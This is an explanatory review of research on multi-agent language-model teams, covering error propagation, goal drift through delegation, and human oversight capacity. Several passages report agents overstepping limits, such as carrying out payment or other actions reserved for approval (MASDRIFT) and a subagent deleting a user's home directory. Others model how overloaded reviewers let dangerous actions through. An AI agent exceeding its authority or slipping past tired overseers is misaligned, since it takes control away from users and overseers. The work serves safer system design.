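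The two added sets of tasks seem to have had no effect on these averages, since the single agent's 46.6% is exactly the mean of its results on the original four. Kim and colleagues also treat each team type's amplification factor as the same for every task, so the factors can't be used to tell which kinds of work are most prone to error amplification.

With 180 configurations, amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks that involved many tools (*p* = 0.007), but with 260 this effect was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.33). Amplification still appeared to do more harm on tasks a single agent already handles well. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), keeps this second result. It holds when Kim and colleagues allow for similarities between results on the same set of tasks, but not when they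 correct for testing 19 effects at once.

The differences between teams are smaller still when measured by factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. Teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the structured figures were easier to verify.

### Planting an error and following it

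Naturally occurring errors are hard to follow, so in *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source in the first agent's instructions. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

The experiment covered six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, which pass work along a chain, adoption of the error rose step by step. In LangGraph and CrewAI, which route work through a central agent, it jumped as soon as that agent adopted the error. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents broadcast to one another, the error spread to almost every agent within three steps. Adoption reached 100% in five of the six frameworks, including some with an agent assigned to review the work or test its quality.

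A simple model of contagion fits these results. Let β be the probability that an upstream agent holding the error passes it on in one round, and let δ be the probability that an agent drops an error it already holds. If *s*ⱼ is the probability that upstream agent *j* holds the error, an agent that does not yet have it picks it up with probability

1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ),

where the product covers all the agents it hears from. For centralised teams the fitted value of β was 0.67. An agent that hears the error from one source has a 67% chance of adopting it, and an agent that hears it from two has an 89% chance. Two sources that both copied the error from a third persuade an agent as effectively as two that checked it for themselves.

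The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025 for every arrangement, so an agent that had adopted the error almost never dropped it. The experiment may overstate how readily agents accept ordinary mistakes. The notice came from the first agent's own instructions, which a model has good reason to follow, and a reviewer may have had nothing to check it against.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the type of error in *OrchestraBench*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations, each using earlier results, and injected one of five failures. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. Each figure in the table comes from 30 runs.

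| Injected failure | Arithmetic: correct final answers | Arithmetic: later stages corrupted | Loan: correct final answers | Loan: later stages corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.6 |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| The context contains false material | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Sub-agents' results conflict | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

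The model recovered best when a tool failed, because it detected the fault and did the calculation itself. When the fault was hidden in the material it was working from, the model carried on. Retrying delayed detection and did not help, because the fault was still there on the next attempt. A more capable model from the same family did not solve the problem either. In the arithmetic version, Claude Opus 4.8 showed nearly the same pattern as Claude Haiku 4.5, although Opus got 10% of the runs with conflicting results right.

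Longer chains had more corrupted stages. For the four failures other than the tool fault, the average rose from 0.9 in three-stage chains to 4.7 in seven-stage chains. Chen, Gu and colleagues note that the design is partly responsible, because a wrong number in such a chain makes every later number wrong. The parts of a travel plan depend less on one another. For example, if the worker misspells the airline's name, the error doesn't affect the hotel booking.

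### Following the size of an error

Adoption treats an error as present or absent, but agents also exaggerate, soften and partly correct errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a model that predicts these changes from one agent to the next. To build it, they run a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an injected error. A separate language model then compares the two versions of each agent's input and output and scores the difference from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source material, and irrelevance to the task.

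REPA estimates how strongly an upstream error shows up in each agent's input and how strongly an error in that input shows up in the agent's output. With only one category of error, these estimates would be two numbers, *a* and *m*, and each step would multiply the error by *m* × *a*. If that product is 0.9 at every step, the error shrinks to 66% of its original size after four steps. If it is 1.2, the error roughly doubles.

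With four categories, the numbers become matrices, so that REPA can also represent one type of error leading to another, such as a false fact that makes a later answer irrelevant. If *W* is the matrix of all the one-step effects, *W*² holds the effects over two steps, *W*³ over three, and so on. REPA adds these up to *L*, the length of the longest path:

*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the error before it propagates. The sum has a finite number of terms because each message can affect only later ones, and REPA treats every turn in a discussion as a separate step.

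Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six kinds of team. REPA predicted how strongly an injected error would affect the final output, and its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.47 for a regression that ignored the intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues caution that these scores describe how a team responds to injected errors, not how likely it is to fail a task.

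REPA can also help choose which agent to repair. It measures how much each agent's work has deteriorated and subtracts the part attributable to the agents upstream. Suppose the transport agent's score has dropped by 0.6 and the lodging agent's by 0.5, and REPA estimates that 0.7 of any drop in the transport agent's work passes to the lodging agent. Then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the lodging agent's drop is attributable to the transport agent, which leaves 0.08. The transport agent has no agents upstream, so its full 0.6 remains, and it is the one to repair.

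Supplying relevant documents to the agent that REPA had picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over supplying none, and the team of agents used 16% more tokens. The gain combines the effect of the documents with that of giving them to the right agent. REPA also requires a normal run to compare with a disturbed one, so an engineer can use it to test a team before deployment, but it would not reveal a single misread arrival time during a real trip.

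### Whether a supervising level contains errors

The case for adding a supervisor to limit the spread of errors has three premises:

1. The supervisor sees the error, or some evidence of it.
2. The supervisor can recognise it as an error.
3. The supervisor does not share the cause of the error.
4. Therefore, a supervising level stops errors before they spread.

All three premises must hold for the same error, so moderate weaknesses compound. If a supervisor sees evidence of 90% of errors, could recognise 60% of those, and does not share the cause of the error in 70% of the remaining cases, it stops about 38% of all errors (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7).

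The best evidence on whether supervisors notice errors comes from a second experiment by Xie and colleagues. When they planted the error in a worker instead of the central agent, average adoption was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The other workers received only what the central agent passed on, which was little. The central agent may have caught the error, or it may just have had no reason to repeat the worker's claim. Low adoption among the workers also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since the central agent can still use the claim in its final answer.

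A supervisor usually sees a summary of the work. The booking worker's report to the transport agent gives the converted time, 08:15, but leaves out the airline's 09:15, so the transport agent has no evidence of the mistake. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, the orchestrator's advantage comes from seeing all the workers' outputs and noticing when they are inconsistent. Only one worker looked up this flight, so the transport agent has no other report to compare with this one.

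How well a supervisor recognises errors depends on the kind of error. Kim and colleagues report these error rates:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | none | 0% | 1.8% |

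Orchestrators reduced omissions most, which they can notice by comparing a report with the request. They reduced numerical errors much less. A misread time zone is closer to a numerical error, because 08:15 is a plausible arrival time. *OrchestraBench* suggests that even visible evidence of an error may not be enough to correct it. The injected failure included conflicting results, yet Sonnet never reached the right answer.

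A stronger supervisor may help less than a stronger worker. Kim and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker model from each of three companies for web research, and every pair did better with the stronger model as the worker. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 scored 42% with 4.5 as the worker and 37% with the roles reversed. This agrees with Advani's earlier finding that language models are poor judges of whether another agent has finished its job.

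The third premise fails when the supervisor is the source of the error. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI, an adoption rate 10.3 times as high in LangGraph, and 6.3 times as high in CrewAI, as when the error began with a worker. A supervisor whose own notes contain the error will compare each worker's report with those notes and find that they agree.

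A supervisor can also make the same error as a worker without having caused it. If the transport agent runs on the same model as the booking worker, it may misread the airline's page in the same way. Using a different model is an obvious precaution, but in the scaling study, centralised teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Most of the mixed teams included a weaker model, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining two equally strong models that make different mistakes.

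The argument works best for errors that start with a worker, leave a visible contradiction or omission, and have a cause the supervisor doesn't share. The misread time zone starts with a worker but leaves no visible contradiction or omission, and adding another supervisor who reads the same report would not change that.

### Checking at the boundary or at the end

The trip planner could have the booking checked when the worker hands it over, or have the whole itinerary checked when it is complete. A check at the subtask boundary compares the worker's report with the airline's record before any other agent uses it. The record lists the arrival as 09:15 in Lisbon, so the check fails and the transport agent looks for another flight. The hotel rooms are still reserved then, and nobody has confirmed anything with the client.

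If the trip planner's final check only compares the parts of the itinerary with each other, it will approve the trip, because the flight, the car and the meeting all fit an 08:15 arrival. If the planner also looks up the airline's record, it will find the mistake, but somebody then has to get the rooms back, move the car and explain the change to the client.

Xie and colleagues measured a version of this delay. They corrected a planted error at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted the rounds of work the error had already affected. The count rose from 1.0 to 2.9 to 3.9, though it almost has to rise with time. It shows how much work may need checking after a late correction, but not whether the agents will resist the correction.

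Whether an early check is worth its cost depends on how likely an error is and how much a late discovery would add. Let *p* be the probability that the report is wrong, *d* the probability that the check finds the error, and *c* the cost of the check. If fixing the error costs *C*ₑ at the boundary and *C*ₗ later, the early check pays for itself when

*p* · *d* · (*C*ₗ − *C*ₑ) > *c*.

Suppose a booking report has a 5% chance of being wrong and the check at the boundary finds 80% of errors. An error found there costs an extra 50 euros for a new flight, while fixing the whole plan at the end costs 400 euros. The boundary check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 350 = 14 euros on average, so it is worth doing if it costs 5 euros. If only 1% of reports are wrong, it saves 2.80 euros and isn't worth doing. But if the check at the end would also miss the error, and the resulting missed meeting costs 5,000 euros,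 the boundary check saves about 40 euros on average even at a 1% error rate.

Xie and colleagues built a program that checks messages at these boundaries. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that follow from the confirmed claims and sends back those that contradict them, along with the evidence. For the remaining claims, which are uncertain, the user chooses whether the program passes them on with a warning, verifies only those from influential agents, or verifies all of them. Across these settings, the program kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. "Landing at 08:15" would be an uncertain claim, so the program would catch the mistake only if it was set to verify that claim. The setting that verifies only influential agents' claims might miss it, because the booking worker may not count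 as influential.

A boundary check needs a source of truth outside the conversation, such as the airline's record for a flight. In another of their experiments, Chen, Gu and colleagues let the system repair a corrupted chain from a state it could trust. Most of the apparent benefit came from telling the system which state that was, and little from the system detecting the fault itself. The check also has to test what the parent task needs. Checking that five seats are booked would pass the wrong flight, so the check should test whether the group lands in time for a meeting at 09:00 Lisbon time.

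Adding more boundaries takes extra turns and can lower the success rate. The centralised teams in the scaling study took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and completed about the same share of tasks overall. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions separately, the orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the planning game, where every move depended on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, partly because it split jobs of a few steps into several delegated subtasks. Checks are likely to work best at boundaries that the task already has, especially just before an agent pays for something or cancels it.

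Boundary checks miss errors that appear only when the parts are combined, such as a total above 6,000 euros. The trip planner therefore still needs a final check that compares the itinerary with the original request.

That comparison matters most if the mistake starts at the top. Suppose the trip planner itself confuses the time zones and tells every agent that the meeting starts at 10:00 in Lisbon. The 09:15 flight now meets the worker's instructions, and the airline's record confirms the arrival time. Every boundary check passes, and so does a final check against the trip planner's own notes. To find the error, somebody has to check the client's invitation or the person's original request.

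## Goal drift through delegation and repair

In Lisbon case C, only the person can relax the budget or the rule against overnight flights. Suppose the booking worker books five seats on an overnight flight anyway and reports that the group will arrive in time. The report is true, and the itinerary passes any check that only compares the arrival time with the 09:00 meeting, but the booking violates the person's request.

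This is goal drift, which is a change to the agents' goal or its limits that nobody with the authority to make it has approved. If the person had agreed to an overnight flight, the same booking would be legitimate adaptation. The itinerary is identical in both cases, so distinguishing drift from adaptation requires a record of who approved what.

Misunderstanding an instruction is different from drifting away from it. A worker told to avoid overnight travel might book a 23:30 departure because it thinks "overnight" means leaving after midnight. It is trying to follow the rule but has misunderstood it. Clearer wording would have prevented that mistake, whereas drift can happen even when every agent understood the instruction at first. The two problems can become indistinguishable after one handoff, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions passes its own version to the next level.

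Sometimes an agent replaces its goal with another, as when a worker told to book suitable seats keeps looking for a lower fare until the seats sell out. In other cases the agents keep the goal but lose a constraint. If the transport agent asks for "five seats to Lisbon, arriving before 09:00" and leaves out the rule against overnight flights, the worker can follow its instructions exactly and still book a flight that violates the original request. A lost constraint is harder to notice than a replaced goal because the agents still finish the task.

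A limit can also stay in an agent's notes but lose its connection to what it limits. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes a goal that is missing from an agent's later context from one that is present but detached from its object, and gives each fault its own repair. For example, a worker might remember that overnight flights are forbidden but apply the rule only to the journey home.

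### What keeps a planner on its task

Classical HTN repair limits drift because the replacement has to serve the same parent task. When every method fails, the repair programs can move up to a higher task, but they can't replace the top-level task.

This protects only what is written into the domain. If every flight method requires a daytime flight, the planner won't choose an overnight one. But suppose the five travellers also want to sit together to rehearse their presentation. If that isn't in the domain, the planner may put them on two separate flights and count the repair as complete.

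A language-model agent that invents its own workaround has no such guarantee, because no library of methods restricts it to approved ways of doing the task. When no flight fits, it might suggest a video call, charge part of the fare to another project, or decide that an overnight flight is acceptable because the meeting is important. Some of these ideas may be good, but an invented fix can also change the request, as when the Wactorz repair removed a division the user had asked for.

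*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents a planner designed to depart from its tasks, but only under directives stated in advance. A directive is a test δ(*s*) that returns true when a state needs attention, for instance because a drone is inside a forbidden zone. Before each action *a*, the planner checks the current state and the state it predicts *a* will produce. If a directive returns true for either, the nonadaptive version stops and waits for a new command. The adaptive version changes its task list to avoid the problem and still tries to reach the user's goal.

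Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested both versions with five simulated drones on a grid where the forbidden zones could move. On average, the adaptive drones reached between 4 and 4.5 of their five destinations and never broke a directive. Drones that ignored the directives reached 2 to 3 destinations and broke them 4 to 6 times per run. The nonadaptive drones never broke one but reached only 2 to 2.5 destinations. The simulation favoured avoidance because each step into or within a forbidden zone used up 20 of a drone's 38 points.

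An adaptive R-HTN planner with one directive for the budget and another for overnight flights would find no permitted action in case C and stop, and someone would still have to tell the person why. When directives conflict, the planner picks one arbitrarily. In a second test, a game character with a directive to avoid monsters abandoned the player's order to collect gold if a monster was standing on it. The game's designer had approved that behaviour but the player hadn't, so whether it counts as drift depends on which of them is entitled to set the character's limits.

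### Subgoals that displace the goal

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal drift" to mean that a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In one example, a search agent has to identify an actress before it can answer a question about her. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. In another, an agent assigned to verify answers keeps rejecting ones that already meet the request, so the team repeatedly revises them. This kind of drift is hard to detect because each step looks reasonable for the agent's role.

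Shen and colleagues added a supervising agent that sees the overall goal and can intervene during the work. Without special training, it raised a single agent's average score on seven sets of questions by 1.84 points. After training, it raised the score by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. In a team of five agents with different roles, the untrained supervisor made performance worse, while the trained one improved it by 5.34 points. The supervisor therefore needed to learn when to intervene, in addition to seeing the original goal.

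Current agents can keep to a goal well on their own but still drift when they continue the work of an agent that has drifted. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise profits largely kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. When they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. An orchestrator that gives a stronger agent a failed worker's full transcript may therefore cause the stronger agent to drift too.

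### Whether a user's limits survive delegation

The largest test of whether agents lose track of a user's limits is *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. The agents have tools for the work the user requested and for actions the user reserved for later approval. In one task, they have to check a queue of payments and prepare a batch for approval, but they can also issue the payments. Nobody tries to trick the agents into taking the reserved actions, but they may take them to finish the job.

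Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two to eight peers, and hierarchies with one to three levels of supervisors above the workers. The table gives averages over five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit counts as lost if it was weakened or missing in the instructions that reached an agent doing the work.

| | Single agent | Peers | One level of supervisors | Two levels | Three levels |
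|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all required steps done | 85.1% | 86.1% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Tasks with a reserved action carried out | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Tasks in which the limit was lost | – | 10.1% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 12.9% |

Adding supervisors helped the teams complete more tasks but made them much more likely to exceed their authority. The third level raised the share of tasks completed by half a percentage point and the share of unauthorised tasks by 8.1 points. Adding peers had almost no effect on either figure.

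Lost limits explain fewer of these violations than the benchmark's name suggests. Limits were not lost more often in deeper hierarchies, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for most of the losses. In the three-level hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the limit was lost in only 1.3%. In most of those violations, the limit seems to have reached the agents, and one of them acted against it anyway. The language model that judged whether limits had survived missed about a sixth of the losses in a validation sample, which is far too few to explain the difference.

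The prompts may explain part of the difference between the architectures. Xu and colleagues instructed supervisors to call any relevant tool that might still be useful before finishing, and workers to complete their assignments end to end, but reminded the single agent to stay within what the user had asked for. They also note that deeper hierarchies had more handoffs and more opportunities to call tools, so depth alone may not have caused the increase. They ran each combination of task, model and architecture only once, in a synthetic environment.

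GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern to Qwen. Teams built on Sol lost the limit in 44.7% of tasks, but its hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only about 1% of tasks. The rate of unauthorised actions rose to 24.9% when Sol led a hierarchy in which the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano filled every other role, compared with an average of 9.4% in Nano-only hierarchies. Sol workers rarely took reserved actions, which had hidden how often Sol supervisors left limits out. An engineer who tested each model separately would therefore have underestimated the risk of combining them.

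Xu and colleagues connect this to an incident in July 2026, when a user asked a coding agent running on Sol to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full file system access, which the user's request had never authorised.

### Assumptions added on the way down

Delegation can also change a task by adding to it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists of facts to look up on the web. In the single-agent version, the model did its own searches. In the delegated version, an orchestrator with no search tool wrote a query for each item, and a second copy of the model carried it out.

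One task was to list the release years of several titles. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 as orchestrator asked the second agent for the release year of the song of that name, which the agent correctly gave as 2015. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, the orchestrator asked about a film. The right book appeared in the second agent's search results three times, but the agent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that as its answer.

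Orchestrators often add detail when they delegate, such as what kind of work a title is, and this helps when they recognise the item. When GPT-5 had to delegate every item and specified the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for books published before its training data ended but only 6% of the time for newer ones. Averaged over all the models and lists, single agents scored 77% on older facts and 75% on newer ones, while forced delegation scored 77% and 66%.

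These errors begin as misunderstandings, since the user gave the titles without saying they were books. The orchestrator then turned a guess into an instruction, and the second agent could not know that the user had left the question open. Passing on the original wording would have removed the false detail but would not have supplied the missing one.

Information was also lost in reports back up the hierarchy. In one case, an orchestrator kept sending agents to a website that blocked them, because the first agent hadn't reported being blocked. On items where a site refused access, single agents found the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation.

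### How losses add up along a chain

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for the loss of intent along a chain of agents. If each handoff loses a share ε of the original intent, the share lost after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.03, a chain loses 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. For a single limit, such as the rule against overnight flights, these figures can be read as the probability that the limit has disappeared. Darapaneni and colleagues chose this value to illustrate the model and did not estimate it from data.

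The formula assumes that each handoff is equally risky and that losses are independent. If losses are not independent, the same loss rate per handoff can produce very different totals. If all the agents run on the same model and drop the same 3% of limits, perhaps because the wording makes them look unimportant, the total loss is 3% however long the chain is. If no two handoffs drop the same limit, the total is 15% after five handoffs and 30% after ten.

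The risk can also change from one handoff to the next. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) points out that in repeated handoffs, one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. If the first agent softens "no overnight flights" to "avoid overnight flights if possible", the next may be more likely to drop the rule.

In MasDrift, more than 70% of lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchy. For example, a chain that loses 10% of limits at the first handoff and 1% at each of the next four loses 13.5% in total. That is close to the 14.1% from the formula, but it needs a different remedy. Removing the last two handoffs lowers the loss only to 11.8%, while making the first as reliable as the others lowers it to 4.9%. For the Lisbon trip, the designer should start by improving how the trip planner passes the person's request to the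 transport agent.

### Whether escalation prevents drift

Leaving a rule out during delegation can cause drift and also remove the worker's reason to escalate. In case C, a worker that knew the rule could stop and ask before booking the overnight flight. If the transport agent left the rule out, the worker sees an ordinary flight with five free seats and has nothing to escalate.

Suppose the worker does know the rule and asks whether it can be waived. The transport agent can't waive it, so it passes the question to the trip planner, which can't either. But if the trip planner no longer has a record of where the rule came from, it may reply "go ahead, the meeting is important." The worker then has an approval that the trip planner had no authority to give, and anyone who checks the booking later may take it as valid. Escalation prevents drift only if the question reaches a level that still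 has the original limit and has authority over it, which in case C is the person.

When a worker's question reaches the person through the transport agent and the trip planner, both agents restate the question on the way up and the answer on the way down. The round trip takes six handoffs. If each handoff has an independent 3% chance of losing something essential, the chance of a loss somewhere along the way is 16.7%. A direct message and reply would reduce it to 5.9%.

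*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a warning after an agent has raised it correctly. In each run, a reviewer identified a reason not to proceed, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handoff message, and a separate agent chose an action based on that message.

| How the message handled the warning | Warning weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
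|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for somebody else to handle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The missing approval often remained in the message, but as a detail to note instead of a reason to stop. An escalation can fail in the same way if "No daytime flights, so the overnight one needs approval" becomes "overnight flight found, approval to follow." The experiment shows how much damage such rewording can do, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken the warning, and under the acting agent's instructions, a caveat alone was not a reason to stop.

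### Passing the original request to every level

The simplest way to avoid restating a limit is to send the person's own words to every level along with the subtask. Sun and colleagues' results support this. Restoring the full warning to weakened messages cut the share of runs with a forbidden action from 85.2% to zero. The full warning included an instruction to stop, the missing requirement, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also brought the rate to zero, but adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%. The transport agent should therefore write "do not book an overnight flight unless the person approves it" rather than "the person prefers daytime flights", which leaves the worker to decide whether an overnight flight is allowed.

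Copying the whole request to the booking worker may expose private information that the worker doesn't need. The worker also can't apply a 6,000-euro limit for the whole trip unless it knows what the hotel costs. Even with the right information, an agent may ignore it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* describes agents that repeated an operation even though the handoff message correctly recorded it as complete, and many of the MasDrift violations occurred even though the limit was apparently intact.

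Xu and colleagues tested a stricter approach, which checks each action against the original request without relying on the working agents to remember it. Before work begins, a separate agent reads the request and writes one rule for each tool. The rule says what the tool may be used for and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. When an agent tries to use a tool, the checker gives the call two scores:

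- Scope: 0 if the call fits the permitted use, 1 if that is unclear, 2 if it doesn't fit.
- Timing: 0 if the tool is allowed now, 1 if it needs approval first, 2 if it is never allowed.

The higher score determines whether the call is allowed (0), sent to the user (1) or blocked (2). An overnight booking would score 2 for scope, regardless of what the transport agent had told the worker.

They compared this with passing the rules down the chain, where each agent could narrow them but not widen them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend much the same remedy for lost intent. Passing the rules down eliminated unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the agents needed to make and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Delegating agents couldn't predict what the agents below them would need, so they narrowed the rules too far. For instance, a transport agent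 might permit only flights, leaving the worker unable to book a train.

Checking calls against the original request reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models but did not eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. No real user took part in the test. The software automatically granted every approval the checker requested, and Xu and colleagues did not count the resulting actions as unauthorised. The test therefore showed that the checker could identify calls that needed a decision, but it did not measure how well a person would handle the requests.

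The original request also goes out of date when someone legitimately changes it. If the person raises the budget to 6,500 euros, a checker that still uses the first version will block a permitted booking. But if any agent can edit the stored request, the checker no longer protects against drift. The stored copy should keep the original wording and list each approved change below it, along with who approved it and what it covers. Recording what each change covers would keep agents from treating permission for one overnight flight to Lisbon as permission for another on the way home.

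## What human overseers can see

In Lisbon case A, the transport agent finds another flight that fits every limit, tells the worker to book it and carries on. It has no reason to ask the person first, but the person may still want to know. People use the word "visibility" for several ways of telling them:

- A record is an entry that somebody can inspect later. It takes nobody's time until they open it.
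- A notice tells somebody what happened while the work continues.
- A request for approval halts the work until a person decides.

An agent that repairs a failure locally doesn't request approval, but it can still record the repair and notify the people affected. If a flight for five travellers is cancelled, for example, a transport agent can change the flight on its own authority, record the cancellation and the new booking, and tell the travellers their new departure time.

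How people respond matters as much as the design. If a request for approval expires after an hour and the agent goes ahead, an overseer who was asleep has in effect only been notified. Similarly, a notice sent to an inbox nobody reads serves only as a record.

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a draft standard format for these events. Each accepted message goes into a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. Review requests, approvals, rejections and escalations are separate types of entry. If a person edits an agent's draft, the entry can hold the change and the reason for it. Shahid and colleagues point out that in many current systems a refusal to decide can look the same as a timeout, so in CHAP an agent that declines to make a decision also leaves an explicit entry.

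### The load on reviewers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 workers that each do 50 tasks a day and escalate 2% of them to a person. That produces 1,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, they take about 83 hours to review, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day.

If a middle level of agents resolves 90% of 1,000 daily requests, people have to review only 100, which takes about 8 hours. But people won't see the other 900 failures unless the agents record them. Sending people a notice for each one would add five hours of reading, at 20 seconds per notice.

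Recording all 900 of a day's repairs and checking a random 5% takes less than four hours, at five minutes per check. Suppose nine of the repairs broke a limit that only a person may change. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Over five such days it is about 90%. Sampling can reveal a recurring problem within a week or so, but it misses 95% of the individual bad repairs on average, so actions that nobody can undo still need approval beforehand.

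Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and a policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

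*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight on this scale as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Supervisors have to choose which agents to examine, and they need summaries of the agents' goals, recent actions and pending decisions. A summary can leave out the evidence of a mistake, as the booking worker's converted arrival time did, so a reviewer should be able to open the underlying record from the summary.

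### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some field data from late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

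Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), or clarify a vague request (13%). Only about a quarter of stops involved access or permission, with 12% to get missing credentials or access and 11% to get approval before acting.

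New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. Supervising this way works only if the user can tell that something is going wrong, and a successful local repair may hide the problem.

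The data don't show whether the agent asked, or people interrupted, at the right moments. A Claude model did the classification, and nearly half of the customers' actions were in software engineering. A programmer watching one coding agent has an easier job than a reviewer handling requests from a thousand workers.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Counting hours assumes that a reviewer is as careful with the hundredth request as with the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models one who isn't. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the others go to the reviewer. When the reviewer's load has reached ℓ requests, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

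*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. With a reviewer who never tired, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard was poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones. Fatigue changed the result:

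| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too little lets its own mistakes through, but escalating too much overloads the reviewer, who then starts approving dangerous actions. The guard's escalation threshold should be lower when the reviewer has the capacity to handle a larger share of actions, and higher when the load rises relative to that capacity.

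By the same formula, one reviewer with a capacity of 50 would catch about 76% of the dangerous requests among the 100 that the middle level leaves each day, if the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the day. Two reviewers with 50 requests each would catch them all. Without the middle level, the company would need 20 such reviewers for its 1,000 requests, rather than the 11 estimated by counting hours.

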